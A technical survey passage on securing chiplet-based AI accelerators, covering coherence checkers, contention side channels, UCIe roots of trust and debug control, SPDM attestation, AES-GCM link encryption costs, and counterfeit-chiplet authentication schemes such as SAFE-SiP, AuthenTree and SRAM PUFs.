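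The researchers also ran pairs of programs on separate chiplets. Performance ranged from 5% below the unprotected system to 6% above it. Two pairs (*bzip2* with *namd*, and *bwaves* with *gcc*) ran faster with the checkers on because CMC-2 limits invalidation broadcasts. When a core writes to a line that only its own chiplet may use, 56 of the other 63 cores are on chiplets that can't have a copy. Without CMC-2, all 56 would receive the invalidation and have to answer it.

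That speed-up depends on a wasteful protocol, though. A directory with exact records wouldn't send most of those broadcasts, so CMC-2 would have less to remove. Chacon, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-based Chiplet Systems*, report that the overhead also falls as the system and its memory grow.

The 4% figure leaves out the trusted operating system, which the team did not design, so it doesn't include the overhead of updating permissions. The simulated cores also wait for every memory access. Cores that didn't wait would hide some of the extra delay, but they would also send more messages at once.

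An accelerator's traffic would probably look more like *sphinx3*'s than *povray*'s. *Fleet* (Chowdhary, Osama et al., 2026), a study of scheduling on multi-die GPUs by AMD's research arm, ran the language model Qwen3-8B on an MI350. When the model handled one request at a time, only 16.4% of level-2 accesses hit in the linear layers, which took up 95% of the time, giving a miss rate of about 84%.

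The delay may matter less on such a chip. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*, measured Nvidia's B300, which has two compute dies. A read from memory attached to the other die took 489 nanoseconds, against 295 for memory on the same side, so another 8 or 12 nanoseconds would make little difference. Bandwidth is the harder problem. One die could read from the other's memory at about 2,650 gigabytes a second. A 128-bit link at 250 megahertz carries 4 gigabytes a second, so the interposer would need more than 600 such links in parallel to match that rate, each with its own checker.

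### Leaks through contention

Neither checker can stop a chiplet from timing its own requests, because those requests are permitted. When two chiplets send packets through the same router or memory controller, one has to wait. A malicious chiplet could repeatedly read its own memory and record when the reads slow down, then infer when a neighbour is busy and perhaps which memory controller the neighbour is using.

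Williams et al. and Knechtel et al. both acknowledge this leak, but neither measured it. The 2022 letter that Williams et al. cite for it contains no timing experiment. We therefore don't know how much an attacker could learn about a model this way, although the regular traffic of language-model inference should make it easier.

Ordinary programs can detect contention on real GPUs without special hardware. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, used contention to find out where compute units sit on Nvidia's H200 and B200, which Nvidia doesn't disclose. They ran a unit of unknown position alongside each known group of units and measured the total cache bandwidth. If the total rose by less than expected, the unit shared that group's connection to the cache. The full mapping took under a minute per GPU and agreed with a debugging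 tool on every card they tested. This was a performance study in which the researchers controlled all the programs, so it doesn't show that one customer can spy on another.

Giving each chiplet fixed time slots on the network would remove much of the signal, but a slot is wasted whenever its chiplet has nothing to send. That waste is a serious drawback on an accelerator, where memory bandwidth often limits speed.

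### Stopping the whole system

When CMC-1 rejects a message, it raises a machine-check exception and the entire system halts, which on a shared machine would stop every customer's work. A Trojan can therefore shut down the package with a single forbidden request. Hostile software might be able to do the same, because the ordinary operating system runs on the untrusted chiplets. An attacker who took control of it could map a forbidden address and try to read it.

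Chacon and colleagues considered isolating only the offending chiplet but concluded that doing so safely would require significant changes to the coherence protocol. Other cores may be waiting for that chiplet's acknowledgements, and its caches may contain the only current copy of some lines. The NYU monitor can drop a bad request and return an error because its test system has no such dependencies.

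A Trojan in a coherent system can already cause a deadlock by withholding or altering messages, so the checkers don't create this weakness. Halting at least protects the data and gives the operator a clear signal that something is wrong. Halting seems reasonable for a machine that handles secrets, but disruptive for a training run in which thousands of accelerators wait for the slowest one.

### Which AI packages are coherent across dies?

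In Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, each of the two compute dies has its own level-2 cache, and the hardware keeps the two caches consistent. Fan and colleagues had one die of a B200 load a line from the other die's memory, invalidated the line on the other die, and then had the first die load it again. The second load took about 360 cycles, as long as a hit in the local cache, so the first load had left a copy in the first die's cache.

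Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on the B300 with hardware counters. When one die repeatedly read an 8-megabyte buffer that belonged to the other, almost all the reads hit the reading die's own cache and almost no traffic crossed the link. Writes to the other die's buffer kept crossing the link, and their bandwidth was 34% lower than for writes to a buffer on the same die.

These measurements don't show which messages the two dies exchange, so we can't tell from them whether the forging attack or GETXspy would work on Blackwell. Writes to memory on the same die sent no data across the link, but the counters record blocks of data and might miss an invalidation message that carries no data. Nvidia also designs both dies, so a Trojan would have to come from its foundry or from inside the company.

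AMD's MI300X and MI350 each have eight compute dies, each with a private 4-megabyte level-2 cache. By default, the hardware doesn't keep these caches consistent. Chowdhary and colleagues explain that an ordinary write on one die leaves old copies in the other dies' caches. To share a result between two dies, software must write the changed lines back from the first die's cache and invalidate the old copies in the second's. Programs can also mark individual memory instructions as applying to the whole device, which uses the coherence hardware but adds delay.

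Packages that combine processor and GPU dies rely on coherence more. AMD's MI300A has three processor dies and six GPU dies that share one memory. According to *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025), each GPU die's level-2 cache enforces coherence with the rest of the package. *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (2025) explains that the large Infinity Cache next to the memory does not take part in coherence. Nvidia's Grace Hopper keeps separate memories for its processor and GPU but joins them with a coherent link.

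Coherence checkers would therefore be most useful in mixed packages like the MI300A, especially if the dies came from different companies. In an MI350, ordinary loads and stores generate few coherence messages for a Trojan to forge. But a malicious compute die there wouldn't need to forge them, because it could send a plain write to any physical address in the shared memory. Only an address check outside that die could stop the write.

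## UCIe: roots of trust, management access and encrypted links

The interposer monitors and coherence checkers need a trusted active interposer. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), the chip industry's main open standard for die-to-die links, also works with passive interposers. In UCIe, the chiplets do most of the checking. They prove their identity, enforce rules from a central die and can encrypt their traffic.

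Ten companies, including Intel, AMD, Arm and TSMC, founded the UCIe Consortium in March 2022. It has more than 150 members, according to Peddie (2026) in *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets*. The consortium publishes specifications and sells no chips, so the security features it specifies protect a package only if chipmakers build them in.

A UCIe link has a main band for data and a side band for control. In an advanced package, the main band has 64 data lanes in each direction. The side band, which has one data wire and one clock wire each way, starts up the main band and gives access to the link's registers. An adapter at each end groups the data into 256-byte units called flits, adds a checksum to each and resends any flit that arrives damaged. The checksum detects accidental errors but doesn't protect against tampering, because anyone who alters a flit can compute a matching checksum.

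### One full root of trust and many small ones

In 2023 the consortium presented a security plan at Hot Chips, a conference on chip design. The slides, UCIe Consortium's *Software Manageability & Security* (2023), list the threats as counterfeit or compromised chiplets, changes to firmware or settings at start-up, leaks of keys or memory, probes on the wires between dies, and access through a debug port. The plan has four requirements:

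- The anchor die, which is the main die of the package, contains a full root of trust. This root handles secure boot and also measures and attests the other chiplets.
- Every chiplet contains a small root of trust, called "RoT-Lite" in the slides. It manages the chiplet's keys and security settings.
- The anchor die's root loads security policies into each chiplet as part of the chiplet's firmware, and the small root enforces them.
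- No secret key travels between chiplets in clear.

Suppose a policy keeps a compute chiplet's debug port closed unless the anchor die authorises its use. At power-on, the anchor die sends the chiplet signed firmware containing this policy. The small root checks the signature, starts the firmware and keeps the port closed. A hostile program that later runs on the chiplet can't open the port, because the small root controls it.

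The rule about keys reflects how exposed the wires between dies are. An attacker who cuts open the package can reach those wires without uncovering the dies. The consortium adds that the wires' known positions make it easier to aim electromagnetic pulses at them.

The plan protects much less well against a dishonest chiplet maker, the NYU team's main concern, than against hostile software and tampered firmware. The small root enforces its policies from inside the chiplet they restrict, and the same vendor normally builds both. A vendor that hides a Trojan in the chiplet could therefore also give it a way to bypass the small root.

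The same slides require management features to be "extremely small" and rule out complex protocols that would need a processor in every chiplet. This is another problem, because public-key signatures, the usual way for a device to prove its identity, require a lot of circuitry or computing time.

### The management network

In August 2024, the UCIe Consortium (2024) released UCIe 2.0, which turned part of the plan into a specification. UCIe 2.0 defines a network for configuring and monitoring all the chiplets in a package. Das Sharma, an Intel engineer who chairs the consortium, describes the network's parts in *UCIe 2.0 Specification*.

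Each chiplet has management elements, which send and receive management messages, and a management fabric that connects them. One element in the package, the management director, discovers and configures the chiplets and serves as the root of trust for management. For example, an operator may request the temperature of a chiplet that has no direct connection to the package's pins. The request enters through a bridge from an ordinary interface such as PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. The management fabrics of the chiplets in between forward it to the target, whose management element sends back the reading.

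Test and debug functions use the same network. Each chiplet has a hub, which is the gateway to those functions, and a set of "spokes" that each carry out one function. One spoke might test the chiplet's memory, while another records what a processor core is doing. The hub gives software a list of the spokes, with vendor and device numbers so the software can load the right driver for each.

Negi and Dixit, in *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*, call the network a control plane that stays active regardless of the data traffic. Both work at Siemens EDA, which sells tools for testing UCIe designs. The network's separation from data traffic is mostly logical, since management messages can share main-band or side-band wires with other traffic. Designers who want separate wires can add a dedicated management port. The smallest such port has four contacts and carries 800 megabits a second each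 way, and an eight-lane port carries 256 gigabits a second.

A message may cross several chiplets. If it is unprotected, a malicious chiplet on its path could read, alter or drop it. Das Sharma says UCIe 2.0 defines security mechanisms whose strength depends on the function.

All of this is optional. A chiplet can comply with UCIe 2.0 without a management network, so an integrator can't assume that a UCIe chiplet has a root of trust or a controlled debug port. Das Sharma reports working silicon for UCIe 1.0 and 1.1, but those versions came before the management network.

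### Why debug access must be restricted

Engineers need debug access to find faults in a sealed multi-die package because they can't attach a logic analyser to the wires inside it. The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Debug Over UCIe* specifies how to carry debug commands and data over a UCIe link, so an engineer can debug a chiplet from outside the package, through neighbouring chiplets.

Debug functions bypass the normal permissions. A scan chain, for example, is a test circuit that connects thousands of a chip's storage cells in a line so that a tester can shift their contents out one bit at a time and shift new values in. If the line includes a register that holds an encryption key, the tester can read the key. A core debugger can halt a processor and read memory with the processor's rights. An address policy doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a component that the policy allows to access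 that memory.

Debug ports are also fast. At 800 megabits a second, the smallest dedicated port could copy the 432 gigabytes of memory in an AMD MI455X in 72 minutes, and an eight-lane port could do it in about 14 seconds. The hidden coherence channel in the previous section would need about nine days. Either port could copy a 256-bit key in under a microsecond. These times ignore message headers and assume the debug function can read memory at the port's full speed.

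Permanently disabling debug access after manufacture would solve this, but the manufacturer couldn't investigate a package that failed in a customer's machine. The UCIe Consortium has published a change notice for the standard that makes access depend on a chiplet's stage of life. It defines states for manufacturing, integration, field operation, failure analysis and end of life. A chiplet reports its state through a standard interface, which also controls test and debug access. A block called the Chiplet Trust Agent provides the chiplet's security services and derives keys jointly with a central Security Director.

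The change from field operation to failure analysis is dangerous because a returned package may still contain a customer's secrets. Volatile memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but keys in permanent storage remain. A chiplet should therefore erase or lock those keys before it opens its debug functions.

### What UCIe 3.0 and 4.0 added

The UCIe Consortium released UCIe 3.0 in August 2025 and kept the management features optional. It doubled the top speed to 64 gigabits a second per lane. A director chiplet can now load firmware from outside the package and pass it to the others, so they don't each need their own flash memory (Das Sharma, *UCIe 3.0 Specification*).

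This gives the integrator one place to control firmware versions, but it makes the director a more valuable target. A simple hardware circuit that writes to registers can handle the download, but each chiplet still needs secure boot to check what it receives.

UCIe 3.0 also extended the side band's reach from 25 to 100 millimetres. The director can then connect directly to every chiplet in a star layout, so no chiplet in between can read or change its messages. This seems to require little extra hardware, since a side-band link needs only a few contacts.

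Two other additions could help an attacker disrupt the package. Chiplets can now send urgent notices that interrupt ordinary side-band traffic and cross one link in at most 60 nanoseconds. Each notice has 32 bits, including a parity bit that detects a single flipped bit, but anyone can compute the parity for a forged notice. UCIe 3.0 also defines shared wires for overheating. Any chiplet in a thermal zone can pull one wire to slow the whole zone, or another to shut it down. These wires have to act instantly to prevent damage, but a malicious chiplet could use them to stop the whole zone. The coherence checkers have a similar problem because they halt the system after one forbidden message.

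The consortium released UCIe 4.0, the newest version, on November 12, 2026 (TechPowerUp, *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*). The new version includes Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State, which is meant to prevent anyone from forging or changing a chiplet's reports about itself. It also includes management channels that protect the integrity of messages in both directions, which lets the receiver detect an altered message but doesn't hide the contents.

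UCIe 4.0 also creates a new point of attack. Its memory protocol, UCIe.mem, moves memory control from the compute die to a separate memory logic chiplet. Peddie expects that memory suppliers could sell such chiplets to several processor makers. The supplier's chiplet would then handle every address and every block of model weights, and could read the weights unless the compute die encrypted them first.

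### An SPDM exchange, step by step

Chiplets must verify each other's identity before they can trust each other's messages. The consortium's 2023 slides place SPDM, the standard for authentication, measurements and session keys, in each chiplet's management software. *UCIe WorkRegister v1.1*, from DMTF, the industry body that maintains SPDM, notes that UCIe relies on existing standards for management and security.

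In this example, the anchor die's root of trust checks a compute chiplet.

1. **Setup.** The two sides agree on an SPDM version and on the cryptographic algorithms they will use.
2. **Certificate.** The anchor die asks for the chiplet's certificate chain. The chiplet's own certificate contains its public key and a signature from the manufacturer, and the chain leads back to a manufacturer's certificate that the anchor die already trusts. This doesn't yet prove anything about the chiplet, because certificates are public and a counterfeit could send a copy.
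3. **Challenge.** The anchor die sends a fresh random number. The chiplet signs it, together with a hash of the earlier messages, using its private key. A counterfeit without the key can't produce the signature. Including the earlier messages also exposes an attacker who changed them to make the two sides choose a weaker algorithm.
4. **Measurements.** The anchor die asks for the hashes of the chiplet's firmware and settings and sends another random number. The chiplet returns a signed list, which the anchor die compares with the approved values.
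5. **Key exchange.** Each side creates a temporary secret number and sends the other a public value computed from it. The chiplet signs the exchange so that nobody can substitute a different public value. Both sides then compute the same shared secret.
6. **Finish.** Each side proves that it has the secret and saw the same messages. Both derive session keys from the secret, with a different key for each direction.

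The key exchange in step 5 uses the Diffie-Hellman method, shown here with small numbers. Both sides start with the numbers 5 and 23. The anchor die generates the secret number 4 and sends 5⁴ mod 23 = 4, where "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. The chiplet generates the secret number 3 and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. The anchor die then computes 10⁴ mod 23, and the chiplet computes 4³ mod 23. Both get 18, which neither has sent. An eavesdropper could break this example by trying every possible secret, so real systems use very large numbers or points on elliptic curves.

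The chiplets can use the SPDM session to set up other keys. In PCIe, one side sends the link encryption keys through the session, which satisfies the consortium's rule against sending keys unencrypted.

SPDM doesn't stop a malicious vendor from giving its chiplet a genuine private key and making it sign false measurements. It also leaves the integrator to decide which measurements to require and how often to take them. The Open Compute Project, a nonprofit that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, covers both decisions in an attestation specification, which also sets requirements for SPDM support.

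The UCIe change notice uses symmetric cryptography, in which both sides hold the same key, to verify a chiplet's state. This needs much less circuitry than public-key signatures, but anyone who can check a symmetric proof can also forge one. The Security Director can check a chiplet this way, but a cloud customer has to trust the director's report of the result.

### How an encrypted link works

Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the receiver detect any change to it. The usual method in hardware is AES-GCM, which combines the AES cipher with a tag that works like a checksum but depends on a secret key.

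The sender numbers its messages with a counter. For each message, it encrypts the counter value with AES to produce a keystream of random-looking bits. It combines the data with the keystream by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips each data bit where the keystream has a 1. It then computes a tag from the key, the counter and the encrypted message. The receiver has the same key and keeps its own count, so it can recompute the tag and reject the message if the tags differ. It recovers the data by XORing the encrypted message with the same keystream.

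The counter prevents replay. Suppose the anchor die sends an encrypted command to open a debug port during a repair, and an attacker records it. The attacker can't read the command but could send it again after the repair. If the command was message 5,000 and the receiver's counter is now at 9,000, the receiver computes the tag with 9,000, finds that it doesn't match and rejects the copy. The counter takes up no bandwidth because each side keeps its own count.

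A sender must never use the same counter value twice with one key. Two messages with the same keystream can be combined so that the keystream cancels out:

(P₁ XOR K) XOR (P₂ XOR K) = P₁ XOR P₂

An attacker who knows or guesses one message can then read the other. Repetition also helps the attacker forge tags. At 4,096 gigabits a second, a link carries 2 billion flits a second. If each flit has its own number, a 32-bit counter repeats after about two seconds and a 64-bit counter after almost 300 years.

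Whether a UCIe link has such encryption depends mainly on the protocol it carries. UCIe can carry PCIe and Compute Express Link (CXL), a related protocol that also supports shared memory. PCIe has an option called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* explains that IDE uses AES-GCM to sign, and optionally encrypt, each packet. CXL has its own version of IDE.

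UCIe can also carry vendor-defined "streaming" protocols. Rea and Choudhary (2025), in *UCIe 3.0 Specification*, give large processors and GPUs built from smaller dies as a typical use. Streaming protocols therefore suit the links between an AI accelerator's compute dies, but a vendor that uses one has to provide its own encryption. If two vendors each design their own encryption, their chiplets probably won't be able to connect securely without further work.

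### The cost at full speed

At UCIe 3.0's top speed of 64 gigabits a second per lane, a 64-lane link carries 4,096 gigabits a second in each direction. An AES engine that processes one 128-bit block per cycle at 1 gigahertz handles 128 gigabits a second. The sending chiplet therefore needs 4,096 ÷ 128 = 32 engines to encrypt the traffic, and the receiving chiplet needs another 32 to decrypt it. For traffic in both directions, each chiplet needs 64 engines.

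Large accelerators move much more data than one such link can carry:

| Connection | Rate in one direction | Engines at each end |
|---|---|---|
| 64-lane UCIe link at 64 Gb/s per lane | 4,096 Gb/s | 32 |
| One HBM4 memory stack at 2 TB/s | 16,000 Gb/s | 125 |
| Reads between the two dies of Nvidia's B300 at 2,650 GB/s | 21,200 Gb/s | 166 |

These engines can run in parallel because each AES block depends only on the key and the counter. They can also compute the keystream before the data arrives, which removes most of the cipher's delay.

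The tags take up bandwidth. A 12-byte tag on each 256-byte flit adds 12 ÷ 256 = 4.7% to the traffic. One tag for every eight flits adds 12 ÷ 2,048 = 0.6%. PCIe's IDE also uses 12-byte tags and allows one tag for up to eight packets.

Sharing a tag adds delay, because the receiver can't check the first flit until the eighth has arrived. On a fully loaded link, eight flits take 4 nanoseconds, compared with hundreds for a memory read on a large GPU. On a quiet link, the sender has to close the group early or the first flit could wait much longer. The receiver could also use the data before checking the tag, but an altered instruction or address might then take effect before the receiver detected the change. For an accelerator that streams model weights, one tag per eight flits with a check before use looks like the better choice.

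Power may matter more than bandwidth. Rea and Choudhary give a target of 0.5 picojoules per bit for a link at this speed in an advanced package, or about 2 watts in each direction. If encryption and decryption together also used 0.5 picojoules per bit, they would double the power needed to move the data. Their share would grow as links use less power. Peddie reports that an optional profile in UCIe 4.0 cuts link power by 30% to 80% for dies that are close together and use similar manufacturing processes, but it does not reduce the power that encryption uses.

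An encrypted link also has to handle ordinary transmission errors. The standard allows one wrong bit in 10¹² at 64 gigabits a second per lane, which is about four errors a second on this link. Each would make a tag check fail and look like an attack. The adapter therefore still needs checksums so it can find and resend damaged flits before the receiver checks the tags.

### A link with encryption built in

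A group at the Technical University of Munich and the Fraunhofer research organisation is designing a small AI system that encrypts the traffic between its chiplets. *Advancing European Semiconductor and Chiplet Innovation Through the Bavarian Chip Design Center* (Amrouch, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes two identical chiplets on a silicon interposer, each with a RISC-V processor core and two AI accelerators. The group considers UCIe excessive for a small, low-power system, so it is extending the open-source PULP Serial Link instead. The link has eight data lanes in each direction and applies authenticated encryption to each packet.

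The group wants the encryption to work in three situations. In the simplest, chiplets A and B trust each other but not the wires between them. Encrypting the link is enough in this case because both chiplets are allowed to see the data.

In the second case, A stores data in memory attached to B, which is untrusted. A must encrypt the data before sending it and keep the key to itself. Message counters aren't enough to prevent replay here. If A writes a new value to memory, B can later return the old value with its old, valid tag. To detect this, A has to track the current version of each block or keep a compact record of all the versions. Amrouch and colleagues require encryption and authentication in this case but don't describe a way to detect old data.

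In the third, A sends data to chiplet C through B. B must be able to read each packet's destination but not its contents. AES-GCM allows this because it can leave a packet's header unencrypted and still include it in the tag, so C can detect any change B makes to the header.

The link can also compress data, which could undermine the encryption. Repetitive data compresses to fewer bytes than varied data, and encryption doesn't hide the length, so an observer might learn something about the contents from packet sizes. Compression is optional, so the designers could turn it off for sensitive data.

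The project is still a design. The group plans to send the chiplets for manufacture in a 22-nanometre process in the second quarter of 2027 and to start assembling the complete system in early 2028. There are no measurements yet of the encryption's delay, power or area.

Even good results would be weak evidence about a large accelerator. The demonstration will detect objects in 300-by-300-pixel images at 30 frames a second, and the chiplets exchange intermediate results in tiles of about 8 kilobytes. If each frame produces 100 tiles, the link carries around 0.2 gigabits a second. One of the AES engines described above could encrypt data more than 600 times as fast.

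### Where the root of trust belongs

UCIe's 2023 plan puts the main root of trust on the anchor die. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, Rambus, which sells security designs to chipmakers, instead proposes putting a full root of trust in a dedicated Main Security Chiplet and a lighter one in every other chiplet.

Rambus mainly argues that a package needs one authority to decide what to trust. A chiplet's certificate shows who made it, but not whether this package should accept it. The maker may have revoked the certificate, or the chiplet may run old firmware or be in a debugging state. If each chiplet kept its own list of revoked firmware, an attacker could look for the one with the oldest list. A central chiplet applies the same rules to all of them. The lighter roots of trust give each chiplet an identity, check its firmware, protect its messages and send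 evidence to the central chiplet.

This is a good argument for a single authority, but the anchor die could apply the same rules without a separate chiplet. The strongest reason for a separate die is that the integrator can choose its supplier and factory independently of the main processor's. Rambus has a commercial interest, since it sells one product for the central role and another for the lighter one.

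The factory that Williams and colleagues trust to make their interposer could probably also make a small security chiplet, which weakens their objection that an untrusted factory could compromise one. Their objection that such a chiplet monitors only part of the traffic is stronger, because two malicious chiplets with a direct link could exchange data without sending it through the security chiplet. They add that a Trojan in the package's network could help a chiplet bypass the defences. Rambus would presumably rely on the lighter roots of trust to stop this, but those are inside the chiplets that might be malicious.

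The interposer, by contrast, checks the traffic but doesn't show who made a chiplet or which firmware it runs. A package with chiplets from untrusted suppliers would need to check the traffic as well as each chiplet's maker and firmware.

The overheads are hard to compare because Rambus gives no figures for area, power or speed. Its proposal requires an additional die, with another set of bonds that can fail during assembly, and a small root in every other chiplet. Link encryption adds 32 engines per direction at each end of a full-speed UCIe link. In the interposer approach, the coherence checkers cause an average slowdown of about 4%, and the approach depends on a trusted factory. A root on the anchor die avoids both the additional die and the active interposer, but gives the anchor die's maker control of the root.

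Combining the approaches isn't straightforward either. If two chiplets encrypt everything they send each other, an interposer between them can't read the addresses it is supposed to check. The chiplets could encrypt only the data and leave the addresses readable, but then the NYU monitor's check for secret values would no longer work. If the interposer held the keys instead, it would have to decrypt and re-encrypt traffic at full speed. A 65-nanometre interposer would have difficulty even receiving signals at 64 gigabits a second per lane.

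If all of an accelerator's logic dies come from one company, the anchor die seems the sensible place for the main root of trust. Customers already have to trust that company, and a separate security chiplet from the same supplier would add little. The case for a security chiplet or a trusted interposer is much stronger when an integrator buys compute dies from companies it doesn't trust.

### The Foundation Chiplet System Architecture

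A chiplet market with many suppliers would need common rules for more than the link. In October 2025, the Open Compute Project (2025) announced that Arm had contributed the Foundation Chiplet System Architecture, a vendor-neutral version of Arm's own Chiplet System Architecture. Ramirez's *Arm Chiplet System Architecture Makes New Strides* describes Arm's version as a set of standards for dividing a system into chiplets and connecting them. More than 60 companies had engaged with that version by the time its first public specification appeared.

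The Foundation version extends this to any processor architecture and covers memory, input and output, and accelerators. Agreement on what each chiplet does could help security indirectly, because an integrator can write stricter access rules for a chiplet with a well-defined function. But the announcement presents the architecture as a way to make chiplets reusable and compatible, and doesn't mention security, including where the root of trust sits or whether attestation or encryption is required.

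A separate Open Compute Project group, the Chiplet Systems Workstream, has taken on those questions. GSOC Solutions' *Driving the Chiplet Revolution* (2025) reports that the group is working on threat models, secure boot, encrypted communication and ways for chiplets from different vendors to trust each other. GSOC Solutions, a chip-design company, co-leads the group with an engineer from AMD. The group uses Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design, as a model but doesn't require it. As of October 2025, it aimed to publish its first specification in the second half of 2026.

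## SAFE-SiP, AuthenTree and InterPUF: proving that the right chiplets were assembled

UCIe's security plan relies on certificates to show who made each chiplet. Other research gives each chiplet a secret signature, which a checker compares with a reference copy. The reference copy must also be protected, because a dishonest integrator who saw it could build the signature into fake chiplets.

Ishraq Tashdid, Tasnuva Farheen and Sazadur Rahman, of the University of Central Florida and Louisiana State University, designed three schemes for checking signatures without exposing them. They published SAFE-SiP in May 2025, AuthenTree in August 2025 and InterPUF in January 2026. They simulated all three designs but did not manufacture them. The schemes are meant for packages that combine chiplets from many suppliers, which are still rare among AI accelerators.

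### Which fakes a signature check can catch

Vashistha and colleagues list five main kinds of counterfeit chiplet. A signature check alone doesn't catch all of them.

- A cloned chiplet is a copy of another company's design. The check catches it if the cloner couldn't copy the signature.
- An overproduced chiplet is an extra one that the foundry made from the designer's own files and sold without permission. If the signature is part of the layout, the extra chiplets have it too. To catch them, the designer needs a different signature in every die and a list of the dies it ordered.
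- An out-of-specification chiplet failed its tests, but someone sold it anyway. Its signature is genuine, so the designer has to record which dies it rejected.
- A remarked chiplet has a false label, such as a commercial part sold as military grade. The signature helps only if the designer's records link it to the true grade.
- A recycled chiplet comes out of a used package, and its signature is also genuine. A silicon odometer, a circuit that measures how much a chip has aged, can reveal it. This kind is probably rare, because dies are hard to remove intact.

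The packaging company can also substitute a chiplet after the integrator has approved the original, so the check has to work inside the finished package. Vashistha and colleagues found neither a universal standard nor an independent body for validating chiplets.

### Comparing two secrets without revealing them

Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. One method, the garbled circuit, evaluates encrypted versions of a circuit's logic gates.

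Suppose a supplier has the string 10 and an integrator has 11, and they want to learn only whether the strings match. The circuit needs three gates. Two of them each compare the two parties' bits at one position and output 1 if the bits are equal. The third outputs 1 if both of the others do.

1. The supplier picks two random numbers, called labels, for every wire in the circuit. One label stands for 0 and the other for 1, and only the supplier knows which is which.
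2. For each gate, the supplier makes a table with four encrypted rows, one for each combination of inputs. Each row contains the label for the correct output. The supplier shuffles the rows so that their order gives nothing away.
3. The supplier sends the integrator the tables and the labels for its own bits. The integrator can't tell what these labels stand for.
4. The integrator also needs the labels for its own bits, but asking for them directly would reveal the bits. It uses oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the supplier offers both labels for a wire and the integrator receives one, without the supplier learning which.
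5. The integrator now has one label per input wire, which lets it decrypt exactly one row in each table. The label from the last gate stands for 0, so the strings don't match. The integrator reads this from a short decoding table that the supplier also sends, as in *Secure Computation Framework for Multiple Data Providers Against Malicious Adversaries* (2020).

This is the table, before shuffling, for the gate that compares the first bits. A0 and A1 are the labels for the supplier's bit, B0 and B1 for the integrator's bit, and C0 and C1 for the output.

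| Supplier's bit | Integrator's bit | Labels needed to decrypt the row | Label inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A0 and B0 | C1 |
| 0 | 1 | A0 and B1 | C0 |
| 1 | 0 | A1 and B0 | C0 |
| 1 | 1 | A1 and B1 | C1 |

Both first bits are 1, so the integrator has A1 and B1, decrypts the last row and gets C1.

If the strings had matched, the integrator would have learned that the supplier's string was the same as its own. A garbled circuit therefore can't hide a signature from a checker that already has the reference copy. The signature can stay hidden only if the checker can't work it out from the reference.

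The basic protocol is also secure only if both parties follow its steps, an assumption called the semi-honest model. A dishonest supplier could garble a different circuit, such as one that outputs the integrator's bits. *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* (2026) explains the model more fully.

### SAFE-SiP: one checking chiplet

In *SAFE-SiP*, each supplier adds three circuits to its chiplet: one that produces the signature, one that garbles it and one that computes a SHA-256 hash. The integrator adds its own chiplet to do the checking.

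When the package comes back from the assembly factory, the integrator's chiplet starts the check through the chiplets' existing test circuits. Each supplier's chiplet replaces every bit of its signature with a random label and hashes the result. The integrator's chiplet compares this hash with the one expected from the supplier's reference. If they match, it saves the hash in write-once memory. At each later start, the package repeats the check and disables any chiplet whose hash has changed.

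With this scheme, the assembly factory doesn't have to be trusted, and the package needs no separate security chiplet. The integrator isn't supposed to see the signatures. But the scheme still needs a trustworthy checking chiplet, which the integrator supplies.

The published equations show how to turn signature bits into labels, but they include no gate tables or oblivious transfer, so it isn't clear how the checker compares the signature without learning it. The random labels also conflict with the saved hash. If the chiplet generates new labels at every start, the hash will change and a genuine chiplet will fail. Reusing the old labels keeps the hash the same, but then an attacker can record and replay it.

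Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman estimate that breaking the scheme takes at least 2^192 guesses, multiplying 2^64 for the random labels by 2^128 for SHA-256. An attacker who can replay a recorded answer doesn't have to guess the labels or the hash.

### AuthenTree: several checkers

In SAFE-SiP, one chiplet checks the others, so an attacker who controls it can approve any fake. AuthenTree instead uses several of the integrator's chiplets, which check one another and then jointly check the suppliers' chiplets.

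Suppose the integrator's chiplets are A, B and C, and a supplier's chiplet is X. X hashes its signature, and a fresh random number in each session prevents replay. If A and B reject X's answer, the package retries with C, over different wires where possible. If C also rejects it, the package excludes X. If C accepts it, the fault is probably in the wiring.

With AuthenTree, a single compromised checker can no longer approve a fake chiplet. But all the checkers come from the same integrator, so a dishonest integrator controls them all. AuthenTree therefore protects the integrator against a bad die in its own package more than it protects suppliers against the integrator. It adds no protection to a package with only one die from the integrator.

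Each checker is supposed to have only part of the reference, so that none can reconstruct a signature alone. Tashdid and colleagues say a threshold number of checkers must agree. In their tests, though, leaving out any one part changed the result, so a single faulty checker could block the whole package.

The team dropped garbled circuits from this design because they concluded that hashing was enough. Hashing hides a long random signature well, but a short one can be guessed. A machine that computes 10^14 hashes a second, about as fast as a modern Bitcoin miner, could try every 64-bit signature in about two days.

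Splitting the reference also makes the SHA-256 hash difficult to compute, because the computation requires the whole input. The checkers would have to either combine the parts, which exposes the signature, or compute the hash jointly with something like a garbled circuit. The paper doesn't describe how they do this.

### Identity from manufacturing variation

Instead of storing a signature, a chip can use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a device-specific secret from small manufacturing variations. The most common kind uses SRAM, the memory in on-chip caches. Each SRAM cell starts up as 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. A few cells change value from one startup to the next, so the chip corrects these errors before using the pattern as a key.

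SRAM PUF technology is already in more than 1.5 billion devices, according to Synopsys' *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF*. Microchip builds a PUF into some of its devices. As its *SRAM Physically Unclonable Function (SRAM-PUF)* explains, the chip extracts keys only when it needs them, so an attacker who opens it while the power is off finds no key.

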